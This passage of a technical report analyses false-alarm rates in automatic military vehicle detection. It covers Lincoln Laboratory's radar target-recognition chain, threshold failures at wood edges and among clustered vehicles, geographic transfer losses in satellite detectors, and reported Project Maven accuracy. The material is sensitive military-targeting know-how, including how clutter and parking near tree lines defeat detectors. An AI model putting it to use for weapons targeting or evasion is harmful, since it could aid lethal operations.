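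The objects mistaken for military vehicles vary by sensor. In visible images, sheds, containers and parked cars have straight edges and corners of about the right size. In thermal images, rocks and metal roofs warmed by the sun can show up as hot spots. Radar responds strongly to two flat surfaces that meet at a right angle, because the pulse bounces off both and returns the way it came. Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka, in *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, note that such corners are rare in nature and plentiful on man-made objects. Tanks, houses and cars all have them. Buildings in towns also hide targets by blocking the sensor's view and casting shadows in which a vehicle has little contrast.

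Targets affect the density indirectly, because finding vehicles under camouflage nets requires a lower threshold.

### Prescreener, discriminator and classifier

The classical design removes false alarms in three stages, each more selective than the one before. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a system of this kind for a Pentagon programme to find mobile launchers for missiles such as Scuds. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes how it worked on images from an airborne radar with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

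The prescreener looks for pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings. It compares the brightness X of a test pixel with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a ring of pixels around it, and keeps the pixel if

(X − μ) / σ > K

A gap between the test pixel and the ring keeps the vehicle's own echoes out of μ and σ. If background brightness always followed a normal distribution, a given K would let through the same share of background pixels on any terrain. Engineers therefore call this a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector, but the rate varies in practice because high-resolution clutter does not follow that distribution.

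The discriminator then examines a square of about 37 metres around each bright spot and tries to reject natural objects. One of its measurements, the fractal dimension, describes how closely the brightest pixels cluster. The program marks the 50 brightest pixels and finds N, the smallest number of two-by-two-pixel boxes that cover them. The dimension is approximately log₂(50/N). In the laboratory's examples, a tree needed 41 boxes (a dimension of 0.29), a target needed 20 (1.32) and the roof of a house needed 21 (1.25), so this measurement separates targets from trees far better than from houses.

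The program combines several measurements by calculating how far an object lies from the average of the training targets, allowing for the usual spread of each measurement and the correlations between them. It rejects the object if the distance is too great. Kreithen and colleagues found that a discriminator with twelve measurements performed markedly worse than one with the best five. They attribute this mainly to a difference between the training and test targets. The laboratory trained the program on vehicles without camouflage or other countermeasures, so each extra measurement gave a disguised target another way to differ from the training set.

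The classifier compares the remaining objects with stored images of known vehicles, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. It rejects an object as clutter if no image matches well enough.

### Local thresholds at the edge of a wood

The prescreener's rule assumes that the ring covers the same kind of ground as the test pixel, which is often false where two kinds of ground meet. In the invented example below, meadow has a mean brightness of 0 decibels and a standard deviation of 2, woodland has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and K is 3.5.

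| Test pixel | Ring around it | μ | σ | Brightness needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open meadow | All meadow | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 dB |
| Inside the wood | All trees | 10 | 3.0 | 20.5 dB |
| Edge of the wood | Half meadow, half trees | 5 | 5.6 | 24.6 dB |
| Small clump of trees | 90% meadow, 10% trees | 1 | 3.7 | 13.9 dB |

A vehicle with a brightness of 22 decibels passes the threshold in the meadow and inside the wood. At the edge of the wood, the rule misses it because the mixture of dark and bright ground raises σ. Crews often park along tree lines for cover, so the rule can fail where vehicles are likely to be. The clump of trees causes false alarms instead, with about 10% of its pixels exceeding the threshold, compared with about 0.02% inside the wood.

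Neighbouring vehicles also distort the ring. If they fill a tenth of it in the meadow, the brightness a target needs to be detected rises from 7 to about 26 decibels, so vehicles parked close together can hide each other. Weatherwax (2005) judged in *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* that the Lincoln detector worked very well if targets were reasonably far apart or the clutter was not too severe.

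### False alarms by type of ground

In a 1995 test described in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance*, Novak, Halversen and colleagues ran the chain over two areas with the same measurements, thresholds and stored images, so the results for the two kinds of ground can be compared directly. The area around Stockbridge, New York, combined trees and open ground with buildings, roads, cars and power lines. The area near Ayer, Massachusetts, consisted almost entirely of man-made objects. The table gives the published counts and the densities calculated from them.

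| False alarms after | Stockbridge, mixed (56 km²) | Per km² | Ayer, built-up (18 km²) | Per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 3,457 | 62 | 4,133 | 230 |
| Discriminator | 709 | 13 | 1,019 | 57 |
| Classifier | 6 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 |

The built-up ground produced nearly four times as many false alarms per square kilometre after the first stage and more than four times as many after the second. Even at Stockbridge, man-made objects caused about half of the prescreener's false alarms. The rest came from natural features such as tree lines, isolated trees and banks of earth.

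These densities show why a single average for a test site is a poor guide to another area. If 90 square kilometres resemble Stockbridge and 10 resemble Ayer, the first two stages leave about 1,700 false alarms. With the same software and number of targets, they leave about 5,200 if the proportions are reversed.

The final densities look similar, but six and three false alarms are too few for a reliable comparison. The detection rate at Ayer is also unknown, because all 136 test targets, tanks and howitzers under camouflage nets, were at Stockbridge. The researchers set the last threshold so that the chain found 90% of those targets. The radar might have missed a tank between houses in Ayer, but the test did not measure this.

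The researchers also chose the discriminator's measurements by trying every combination on the Stockbridge targets and clutter, so the Stockbridge result shows the chain's best-case performance. They did not use the Ayer data to make that choice, so Ayer's low final count is more convincing evidence that the chain can reject unfamiliar buildings.

Clutter is uneven within a region too. In *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) plotted the density of more than 43,000 false alarms from a radar detector, which averaged 170 per square kilometre. If the false alarms had been randomly distributed, nearly every square kilometre would have had between 130 and 210, but the actual densities varied much more widely.

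Sisterson and colleagues considered forest around well-populated areas the worst case, perhaps because it combines man-made objects with many boundaries between kinds of ground. Their planning figure for this terrain was 110 per square kilometre, which is below the average in their plot, so the two numbers probably come from different thresholds or images.

### The cost in missed targets

The false alarms mattered because drones were about to deliver far more imagery than analysts could search. Planners expected the radar on the Global Hawk drone to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of North Korea. DARPA therefore funded Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. According to *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about 30 minutes to produce a target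 report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes of receiving the data.

They tested the chain on 30 square kilometres of clutter and 1,528 vehicle images from the MSTAR programme, in which the backgrounds are linked to the vehicle types. The table also lists the results for camouflaged vehicles from the 1993 study, which used 5 square kilometres of clutter.

| After | Detection rate, 1993 | False alarms per km², 1993 | Detection rate, SAIP | False alarms per km², SAIP |
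|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 82% | 30 | 95% | 30 |
| Discriminator | 75% | 3 | 90% | 1 |
| Classifier | 70% | 0.3 | 80% | 0.1 |

In the SAIP test, the discriminator removed about 29 false alarms per square kilometre but lost five of every hundred targets. The classifier removed less than one more false alarm per square kilometre and lost another ten targets. As false alarms become fewer, removing each one loses more targets, because the false alarms that remain most resemble targets. Even 0.1 per square kilometre would produce 14,000 false alarms over the area Global Hawk covers in a day.

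The 1993 chain found every uncamouflaged vehicle at all three stages, but the researchers had used those same vehicles to train it and set its thresholds.

Vehicles that are not targets are especially hard to reject. The SAIP classifier could identify ten vehicle types, which did not include the Humvee. At 1-metre resolution, it misidentified 110 of 194 Humvee images as one of the ten, most often the M113 armoured carrier. It did much better with the M35 truck, rejecting 185 of 196 images. A town or base full of non-target vehicles could therefore produce many more false alarms than the test clutter did.

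### Clutter at ground level

DARPA also sponsored an unmanned ground vehicle programme from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Colorado State's *LADAR ATR Probing* describes a multi-sensor recognition system for that programme. An algorithm first picked out possible targets in laser-radar images, much as the Lincoln prescreener did.

The Fort Carson data collection of November 1993 belongs to research on reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition. A commenter quoted in *Detecting Tanks* called it probably the most commonly reused dataset in the field, though that is only an impression.

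False alarm rates at ground level are hard to express per square kilometre because the area searched keeps changing. A camera on a vehicle may have a view of 50 metres to a hedge in one image and several kilometres to a ridge in the next.

### Deep detectors and simulated backgrounds

Deep detectors replace the hand-built measurements with learned ones. A network can learn what the edge of a wood looks like, instead of applying a fixed rule there, if its training images contain enough such edges. It learns to ignore clutter by training on the parts of those images without labelled objects. If those parts show only open country, training never penalises the network for marking a shed or a delivery van as a tank.

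Towns can also lower the detection rate, as thermal tests by Lenhard and colleagues suggest. Scores in those tests were low for drones in urban scenes, although detecting a drone against buildings is a different problem from detecting a vehicle hidden between them.

Military images with varied backgrounds are scarce, so researchers also simulate them. In *The effect of simulation variety on a deep learning-based military vehicle detector* (2023), Eker, Heslinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on images of 3D vehicle models placed in front of diverse background scenes, then tested it on real images of military vehicles. They varied the backgrounds, the number of images, the vehicle models and their textures, the distance to the camera and the rotation of the vehicle, because researchers did not fully understand which variations matter or how much variety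 a detector needs.

To find out whether more varied backgrounds or more images improve a detector, a researcher has to change one without the other. For example, two training sets could each contain 10,000 images of the same vehicles in the same positions, with ten backgrounds in one set and 1,000 in the other. If the detector trained on 1,000 backgrounds does better on real images, the gain comes from the variety of backgrounds. Comparing 1,000 images on ten backgrounds with 10,000 images on 1,000 backgrounds would mix the two effects.

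The number of backgrounds needed also depends on their purpose. Placing every vehicle type in front of the same scenes removes the link between vehicle type and ground in MSTAR, and a modest number of scenes may be enough. Training a detector to ignore clutter is more demanding because the scenes must include the kinds of objects the detector will encounter. A hundred more views of forest would probably do little for a detector intended for a town.

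Images of vehicles mainly test whether a detector finds them. To measure false-alarm density, researchers also need large areas of real ground without targets, such as the 74 square kilometres in the Stockbridge and Ayer tests.

### Ten wrong detections per square kilometre

*The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), apparently from The Economist, gives a rare public figure for wartime false alarms. It reports that Project Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine.

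The review gives no date, sensor, class of object or confidence threshold for the figure. It also does not state whether the figure came from a test or an estimate, or whether a destroyed tank counted as a wrong detection. Official confirmation is unlikely because, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Lawfare also notes that Manson relied on hundreds of interviews.

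Suppose the figure holds across 100 square kilometres that contain 20 vehicles, and the detector finds 60% of them. The 60% is an assumption, since the review gives no detection rate for Ukraine. The detector then marks 12 vehicles correctly and makes about 1,000 false detections, so about 1.2% of its boxes are right. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each box needs about 2.8 hours to check them all, and eight vehicles remain undetected.

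If 1,000 vehicles were in the same area, the detector would find 600 of them and still make about 1,000 false detections, so more than a third of its detections would be correct. A detector with this density of false alarms can be tolerable where forces are concentrated but nearly useless in a search for a few scattered launchers.

At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, the Lincoln chain would produce only ten over this area. But its designers tested it on two types of vehicle, both recorded at one site, and adjusted it to the clutter around them, so the lower rate does not mean it is 100 times better than Maven.

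### Analysts, movement cues and a second sensor

Sisterson and colleagues divided the work between software, which can search large volumes of imagery but is poor at using context, and analysts, who are good at using context but can search much less imagery. The radar planned for SAIP covered 2.3 square kilometres per second and produced an image of about 138 square kilometres every minute, so each of two analysts had about two minutes per image. At one false alarm per square kilometre, an analyst would have less than a second to check each one. At 0.1 per square kilometre, the analyst would have nearly nine seconds, but to reach that rate the classifier rejected an extra ten of every hundred targets.

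Analysts who see only the software's candidates cannot recover a vehicle it has discarded, and they may also reject real targets among those candidates. If the software passes 80% of targets and a hurried analyst accepts 90% of those, the final detection rate is 72%.

SAIP's analysts could also request a higher-resolution image. At a resolution of 1 metre, and without the image sharpening that SAIP used, the classifier rejected only 22 of 244 Humvee images, compared with 187 at 0.3 metres. Taking another image requires time, however, and a vehicle may have left before the radar returns.

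Movement cues remove objects that stay in place. SAIP compared the objects in a new image with those in earlier ones, so it could discount houses and power-line towers. But this can also remove a tank that has not moved since the earlier image, while leaving in a newly parked civilian car. Novak and colleagues left this comparison out of their 1997 test, so their SAIP results don't measure its benefits or drawbacks. The radar method in *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* predicts the ground from a stack of images, so it needs suitable images of the same place.

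A second sensor can check the first. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real vehicles and 10% of the false detections in the Ukraine example. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut the false detections from 1,000 to 100 but also lower the detection rate from 60% to 48%. The benefit is smaller if both sensors make the same mistakes. For instance, a parked truck with a warm engine can resemble a military vehicle in both visible and thermal images.

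The US Army has tried adding a colour camera to a ground-penetrating radar to search for explosive hazards, as the radar produced too many false detections by itself. Havens, Spain and colleagues (2010) analysed this system in *Improved detection and false alarm rejection using FLGPR and color imagery*.

Software can avoid some of the loss by weighing the measurements together instead of requiring each sensor to confirm the target separately. The Lincoln radar offers a test because it sent and received radio waves in both horizontal and vertical orientations. With only the horizontal signal, the chain produced 229 false alarms at Stockbridge while finding 90% of the targets. Combining the orientations cut the false alarms to six at the same detection rate. In the 1993 study, combining them raised the detection rate for camouflaged vehicles from 24% to 70%, with the final false-alarm density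 held at 0.3 per square kilometre. These signals came from one radar on one aircraft, so the researchers did not have to match images taken from different places or times, as they might with two separate sensors.

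## Satellite and aerial detectors in regions they were not trained on, 2016 to 2026

The Lincoln Laboratory tests compared two kinds of ground in the north-eastern United States, but a detector for satellite images may have to work in any country. Its developers usually have labelled images from only a few. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used public collections of labelled satellite and aerial images to measure how well a model performs in a new city, country or continent. Most of these tests use civilian subjects such as buildings, power lines and parked aircraft. In some of them, a model that does well in one region fails almost completely in another.

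### What differs from above

Depending on the region, soil may be pale sand, red clay or dark peat. Roofs may be flat concrete in one country and red tile or sheet metal in another, and streets may follow a grid or wind between walls. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (Lee, Seo and Jung, 2021) adds several causes of variation between images that are unrelated to the place itself, including the type of satellite, its pixel size and the positions of the satellite and the sun. The paper also cites work in which a model did worse because colours shifted between two regions imaged by the same satellite.

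The length of a shadow depends on the sun's height, which varies with latitude, season and time of day. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e) on flat ground, where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) contains satellite images of airfields taken with the sun between 10.7 and 79 degrees above the horizon. Over that range, the shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres high shrinks from 13 metres to half a metre, or from 44 pixels to fewer than two at 0.3 metres per pixel.

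The satellite's viewing angle can matter as much as the region. In *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues used 27 views of Atlanta that one satellite took within five minutes, from almost directly overhead to 54 degrees off the vertical. They trained networks to outline buildings and scored them with F1, which combines precision P and recall R (the detection rate) as 2PR/(P + R). Several of the researchers worked at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

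One network, trained on images taken within 25 degrees of the vertical, scored 0.59 on such images and 0.04 on images of the same buildings taken from 40 degrees or more. A network trained on the slanted images scored 0.27 on them. Of the 0.55 drop, 0.23 therefore came from the mismatch between training and test angles, and the other 0.32 from information lost in the slanted views. Images needed urgently are often slanted. The first clear high-resolution public image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria, for example, was taken from 51.9 degrees off the vertical. A difference in scores between a well-photographed city and a crisis zone may therefore reflect viewing angle as well as region.

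A new region can also change which objects are present. Lee and colleagues define a nuisance factor as something that alters the image but is independent of the object's label, as a drone's height usually is. Region often does not meet this definition. If nearly every tracked vehicle in the training images is a tank, a detector can identify tanks by their tracks alone, but this method fails in a region where excavators are common.

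### Splitting images by tile, city or country

Researchers usually cut large satellite images into small square tiles, using some for training and the rest for testing. Weir and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of tiles to training and kept all views of a tile together so that no test building appeared in training. But when a continuous area is split 80/20 at random, about 99.8% of test tiles away from the border share an edge with at least one training tile. The neighbouring tiles show the same soil, roof style and often the same street, in the same sunlight.

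*Do Deep Learning Models Generalize to Overhead Imagery from Novel Geographic Domains?* notes that most benchmark tests of overhead imagery use roughly the same locations for training and testing. Beery and colleagues avoided this weakness by testing on wildlife camera images from new locations.

Testing a detector on adjoining ground may not be enough to show how it will perform in another region. *Monitoring spatial sustainable development* (De Jong, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020) reports on a project by European statistical offices to find solar panels in aerial photographs. One classifier, trained on the Dutch city of Heerlen, detected 91% of the test tiles with panels and wrongly flagged 3% of those without. In an adjoining area it detected 96% and again wrongly flagged 3%. However, the project's models did far worse when applied across the border between the Netherlands and Germany.

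Splitting a dataset by city puts all images of each city in either the training set or the test set. *City-Scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery v2* (2019) describes a collection of 40 cities, with 25 for training and 15 for testing. Two similar cities from one country can still fall in different sets, so a good score shows only that a model works on new cities similar to those it was trained on.

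Splits by country or continent are harder tests, but a single group can contain very different places. A score for Africa, for example, combines Cairo with villages in the Congo basin. *OT on the Map* (2026) therefore measures differences between 25 countries or regions instead of five continents. It also uses only images from 2016 and 2017, so that changes over the years are not mistaken for differences between places.

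### Atlanta and Las Vegas

Weir and colleagues also took their building-detection network trained on all views of Atlanta and ran it on images of Las Vegas. They then trained the same type of network on Las Vegas and ran it on near-vertical images of Atlanta. Their F1 scores give every term of the decomposition.

| Training → deployment | A(S,S) | A(S,T) | A(T,T) | Drop | Signal loss | Mismatch gap |
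|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta → Las Vegas | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Las Vegas → Atlanta | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.68 |

The two cities were about equally hard for networks trained on them, so almost the whole drop came from the mismatch between the training city and the test city. Training on images from 27 viewing angles did not help the Atlanta network in a new place.

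The result does not show that regional appearance alone caused the failure, because the images of the two cities also came from different satellites. WorldView-2 took the Atlanta images in December 2009, while WorldView-3 took the Las Vegas images, which *SpaceNet* (2018) describes. Weir and colleagues matched the brightness and the order of the colour channels, but do not mention matching the pixel size. Each pixel covered 0.5 metres in Atlanta and about 0.31 metres in Las Vegas. A house 15 metres wide therefore spans 30 pixels in Atlanta and 49 in Las Vegas, a larger change than the 25% zoom the researchers applied in training.

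An outline counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true outline exceeds 0.5, so a network that merged a row of houses into one block would score zero for all of them, even if it had marked most of the right pixels.

A second test from Las Vegas gave a less extreme result. *Map Generation from Large Scale Incomplete and Inaccurate Data Labels* (2020) reports that a building-detection network trained there had a recall of 82% in Las Vegas and 25% in Austin, Texas. A network of the same type reached 73.2% in a comparison on Austin's own data. If that network was also trained on Austin data, signal loss accounts for about 9 of the 57 points lost and mismatch for 48. The two studies are not fully comparable, because recall ignores false alarms and the Austin labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Both results still point to mismatch as the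 main source of the loss.

### Power lines with one region held out

For *GridTracer*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) labelled electricity towers and lines in images covering 264 square kilometres of Arizona, Kansas and New Zealand. They resampled all the images to 0.3 metres per pixel so that pixel size did not differ between regions. They trained detectors on all three regions, on the test region alone, or on the other two regions, and always tested them on the same images.

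The scores below are a form of mean average precision (mAP) that counts a tower as found if the predicted centre lies within 3 metres of the true one. The last row shows how well a second group of human annotators matched the labels on a fifth of the test images.

| Training images | Arizona | Kansas | New Zealand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three regions | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
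| Test region only | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Other two regions only | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Human annotators | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The average mismatch gap, the difference between the second and third rows, is 0.48. A separate network that marked the power lines had an IoU of 46.7% when trained on all three regions, but only 11.9% when the test region was left out of training.

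Adding images from other regions to the local ones raised the average from 0.57 to 0.61, but using them alone lowered it to 0.09. The gain from adding them therefore does not show that enough foreign images would eventually make local ones unnecessary.

Electricity towers are unusually hard to detect. From above they have few features apart from their shadows, and the lines between them can be a single pixel wide and disappear against pale ground. Towers in New Zealand were also smaller than those in the United States and much closer together. When Huang and colleagues left each region out of training in turn, performance fell least in Kansas, perhaps because its grid resembles Arizona's, but the resemblance did not help in the same way when Arizona was left out. Three regions are too few to establish how similarity between places affects transfer.

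### Solar panels and the choice of threshold

De Jong and colleagues had experts check a classifier at about 10,000 sites in densely built Bonn and the much less built-up Düren. Both are in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where the classifier's training images came from.

| | Bonn | Düren |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with panels that the classifier found | 105 of 119 (88%) | 37 of 90 (41%) |
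| Sites without panels that it flagged | 2,100 of 5,127 (41%) | 177 of 4,664 (4%) |

De Jong and colleagues attribute the false alarms in Bonn to roof windows and other grid-like structures in the dense city. But the classifier also found a much larger share of the real panels there. A threshold that is too low for the scene raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, as in the earlier example of vehicles at dusk. A separate threshold for each town might therefore have removed many of Bonn's false alarms and recovered some of Düren's missed panels, but working out how many would require the classifier's raw scores.

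A detector trained on the German images found 66% of the sites with panels in the Bonn and Düren test and wrongly flagged 13% of those without. Around Heerlen, across the border in the Netherlands, it found 86% of the sites with panels and wrongly flagged 41% of those without, in images with the same 10-centimetre pixels.

The detector was three times as likely to flag an empty site in the Netherlands as in Germany. Its precision still rose from 10% to 39%, because 24% of the Dutch sites had panels, compared with 2% of the German ones. Someone comparing precision alone would have thought that the detector worked better on the Dutch sites.

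### Land use and the worst-scoring region

The satellite task in *WILDS* asks a model to sort images into 62 kinds of land or building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The images come from a collection called Functional Map of the World. The usual score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst:

worst-region accuracy = min over r of Acc_r

where Acc_r is the share of images from region r that the model classifies correctly. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the regions are Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and Africa usually comes last. It has the second-fewest training images, after Oceania, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation.

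According to *Accuracy on the Line*, this test splits images by year, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and both sets come from all over the world. It is therefore not a test in unseen regions, although writers sometimes present it as one. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), for example, describes a test set of 17 countries that the training set leaves out.

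The better model in the comparison reported earlier (48.6% against 32.3%) had trained on a mixture that included images from the later years. The 16-point gap therefore measures how much such images help in the region where models struggle most. It does not measure how much performance would drop if a model had never seen that region, and that drop would probably be larger.

*WILDS* also tested three training methods designed to make models less dependent on where or when an image was taken. All three did slightly worse than ordinary training, which reached 32.3% accuracy in the worst region on images from the later years. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group of images currently has the highest loss, reached 30.8%, and the other two reached 31.7% and 30.0%.

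The worst group's score is also less reliable when groups are small. Like *WILDS*, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) leaves images labelled "Other" out of its regional scores. For wildlife cameras, where some locations have only a handful of images, it averages only over locations with at least 50. Even with 50 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the lowest score among many small groups may be due to chance.

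### Aircraft, cars and military vehicles

Aircraft detectors probably lose less performance in a new region than building detectors do, because airliners look much the same at any airport and usually stand on concrete or asphalt, while buildings vary from region to region. Shermeyer and colleagues provide indirect support for this.

Their real images cover 112 locations in 22 countries. They chose most of the sites at random within climate zones in the United States and Europe, then looked for images from different seasons. About 9% of the 253 scenes show snow and 13% show cloud. They also generated 50,000 synthetic images of 15 airfields with a simulator that varied the vegetation, weather and sunlight. They trained detectors on real images, on synthetic images alone, or on synthetic images followed by about a tenth of the real ones, and tested them all on real images. These are the mAP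 scores of one detector, Faster R-CNN, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Task | Real | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then a tenth of the real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find aircraft | 96.8 | 87.0 | 95.3 |
| Find civilian aircraft and give their size class | 92.2 | 59.1 | 89.2 |

A detector trained only on simulated satellite images still found aircraft well in real ones. Only three of the simulated airfields had counterparts among the real sites, so many of the real locations were also new to it. But the experiments vary the source of the training images, not the region, so they do not directly measure how much performance drops in a new region. An overall score can also hide a failure in snow. If 9% of the aircraft were in snowy scenes and the detection rate there were 30 percentage points lower, the overall rate would fall by less than three points.

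Without real images, the score for finding aircraft was 10 points lower, and the score for naming their size class was 33 points lower. The drop in the size-class score matters more for military use. A detector in a new region might similarly keep marking vehicles but confuse tanks with trucks.

Cars are closer to military vehicles than aircraft are, and one network identified them much less accurately in a German city it had not been trained on. In *Generalizing Deep Models for Overhead Image Segmentation Through Getis-Ord Gi\* Pooling*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained the network to assign every pixel of an aerial image to a class such as road, building, tree or car. They used images of Potsdam, a historic city with large blocks, and Vaihingen, a much smaller place with many detached houses. When the network was trained and tested on the same city, its average intersection over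 union (IoU) across classes was about 66%. When it was trained on one city and tested on the other, the average fell to 35% in one direction and 15% in the other. The IoU for cars was between 55% and 61% within the same city, but 26% and 4% across cities.

The car score fell between the two cities even though cars have a standardised shape and both cities are in the same country. Pixel size probably explains part of the loss, since a 4.5-metre car is 90 pixels long in the Potsdam images and 50 in the Vaihingen images. A method that also learned from unlabelled images of the other city raised the car score from 26% to 37% in the easier transfer direction, recovering some of the loss without new labels.

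Military vehicles share one advantage with aircraft, because armies in many countries use the same models and a T-72 has the same hull wherever it is. But vehicles are much smaller. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a 7-metre tank is about 23 pixels long, while a 40-metre airliner is about 133. Their surroundings also vary as much as those in the mapping tasks, because crews park in fields, under trees and beside houses, and use paint and nets to make the vehicles blend in. In a new region, detectors will probably lose less performance on military vehicles than on building outlines or power lines, but more than on aircraft on concrete. This estimate is based on the nature of the objects, as none of these tests includes armoured vehicles.

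False alarms may not follow the same order, because they depend mainly on the background.

### Larger pretrained models

Engineers build many newer systems by adapting a large model, already trained on a vast collection of images, to a particular task. This pretraining could raise accuracy by a similar amount in every region, or it could help most in regions with few labelled images and so narrow the accuracy gap between regions.

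*Accuracy on the Line* favours the first possibility. It found that, across models, accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data. A better model therefore tends to do better in both settings, but this alone does not close the gap. Suppose one model scores 50% on average and 32% in Africa, and each further point on the average brings one more point in Africa. A model that averages 70% would then score 52% in Africa. The gap would still be 18 points, and the error rate in Africa would rise from 1.36 to 1.6 times the average error rate. The gap narrows only if Africa gains more than one point for each point on the average.

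Results from 2025 and 2026 do not overturn this. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* adapted four versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to the *WILDS* satellite task. It claims that its training method consistently improved robustness, but it again compares performance between years, not in unseen countries.

Geoawesome's *Can GeoAI Finally Map Whatever We Ask For?* describes GeoSeg-OV, a 2026 system that uses CLIP to mark whatever type of land cover a user names. Its developers tested it on seven datasets from more than 90 cities on six continents. It beat the best earlier trainable methods by an average of 2.5 or 2.7 points of IoU, depending on the training data. Covering this many cities is an advance on tests with two or three. But the higher average does not show whether the weakest regions caught up, because it could come from large gains in a few cities.

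*GeoFormer* (2026), which estimates building heights from satellite images, makes a stronger claim with less support. The paper describes its results in Suwon, a city absent from training, as evidence of high accuracy under real shifts in the data. The root mean square error there was 3.6 metres, but the test covered only the 63% of samples with moderate building density and average heights between 5 and 15 metres. If heights were evenly spread over that range, estimating 10 metres for every sample would give an error of 2.9 metres.

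Hao Li and colleagues (2023), who studied how to detect unmapped buildings in sub-Saharan Africa, suggest that a detector may need different parameters in different parts of the world.

Larger models have probably raised accuracy in most regions, but these results do not show that they have made accuracy more equal across regions. To test this, researchers would have to train a small and a large model without any labelled data from one country, then compare the two models' accuracy in that country and in countries the labelled data covered. They would also need to check whether the pretraining images included the excluded country, which is difficult when those images were collected from the web.

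### How many local labels recover the loss

A small number of labelled images from the new region can be worth more than a large number from elsewhere. The benefit can be expressed as the share of the mismatch gap that k local labels remove:

recovered share = [A_k − A(S,T)] / [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

where A_k is the accuracy after adding them. A share of 0 means that the labels did nothing, and a share of 1 means that the model matches one trained fully on local data.

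With synthetic images as the training condition and real images as the deployment condition, this calculation gives the aircraft detectors 85% for finding aircraft and 77% under stricter overlap rules. A tenth of the real collection contains roughly 1,500 labelled aircraft. The detector had already learned aircraft shapes from about 630,000 synthetic examples, so it mainly needed the real images to learn how satellite photographs differ from simulated ones. Moving a detector between two real regions might require fewer or more labels.

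Robinson (2022), in *Fast Building Segmentation From Satellite Imagery and Few Local Labels*, trained a small model for a single satellite scene instead of transferring one from elsewhere. With 527 building outlines, equivalent to about 0.56 square kilometres of fully labelled ground, the best model found 87% of the buildings held back for testing. Its building counts in squares of 200 by 200 metres matched the true counts closely (R² = 0.93). Robinson also applied the approach to a case study in Amman, Jordan. The results show that a local model can be trained with few labels, but without a transferred model's score on the same scene, they don't show how much of the accuracy lost in transfer local training recovers.

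One person can outline 527 buildings in about four and a half hours, at 30 seconds each. Examples of military vehicles are much harder to collect. If there are 20 vehicles per 100 square kilometres, as assumed earlier for Ukraine, 500 examples would require about 2,500 square kilometres of images, and analysts would first have to find the vehicles without a reliable detector. Images of the region without military vehicles are far easier to obtain. A detector can learn from them to ignore local sheds and farm machinery, but it can't learn what a tank looks like under local trees.

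## Project Maven in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven is the best-documented case of a military detector being used in different regions. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and its models have since been used over scrub in Somalia, dust in Afghanistan, jungle in the Philippines and snow in Ukraine. Even so, the public record is thin. The Pentagon has released no test reports, and most of the accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson's book, interviews with her or reviews of the book.

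### The first models, 2017 and 2018

The first models searched video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people had labelled more than 150,000 images to train them, and that the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. A set that large was meant to cover the variety of operating conditions. Allen's examples of these conditions were altitude, viewing angle, image resolution and object density, and did not include terrain or weather.

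In December 2017 the team took the models to a war zone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the models correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team had refined the software six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said the place differed from the training video, for example by having more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that some of the videos had not shown. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for adjusting the software.

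The 20-point gain suggests that much of the early error came from a mismatch that local images could correct. But the report does not identify the video used for scoring. If it came from the same few places as the refinement images, the score would overstate how well the software worked elsewhere, even in the next valley.

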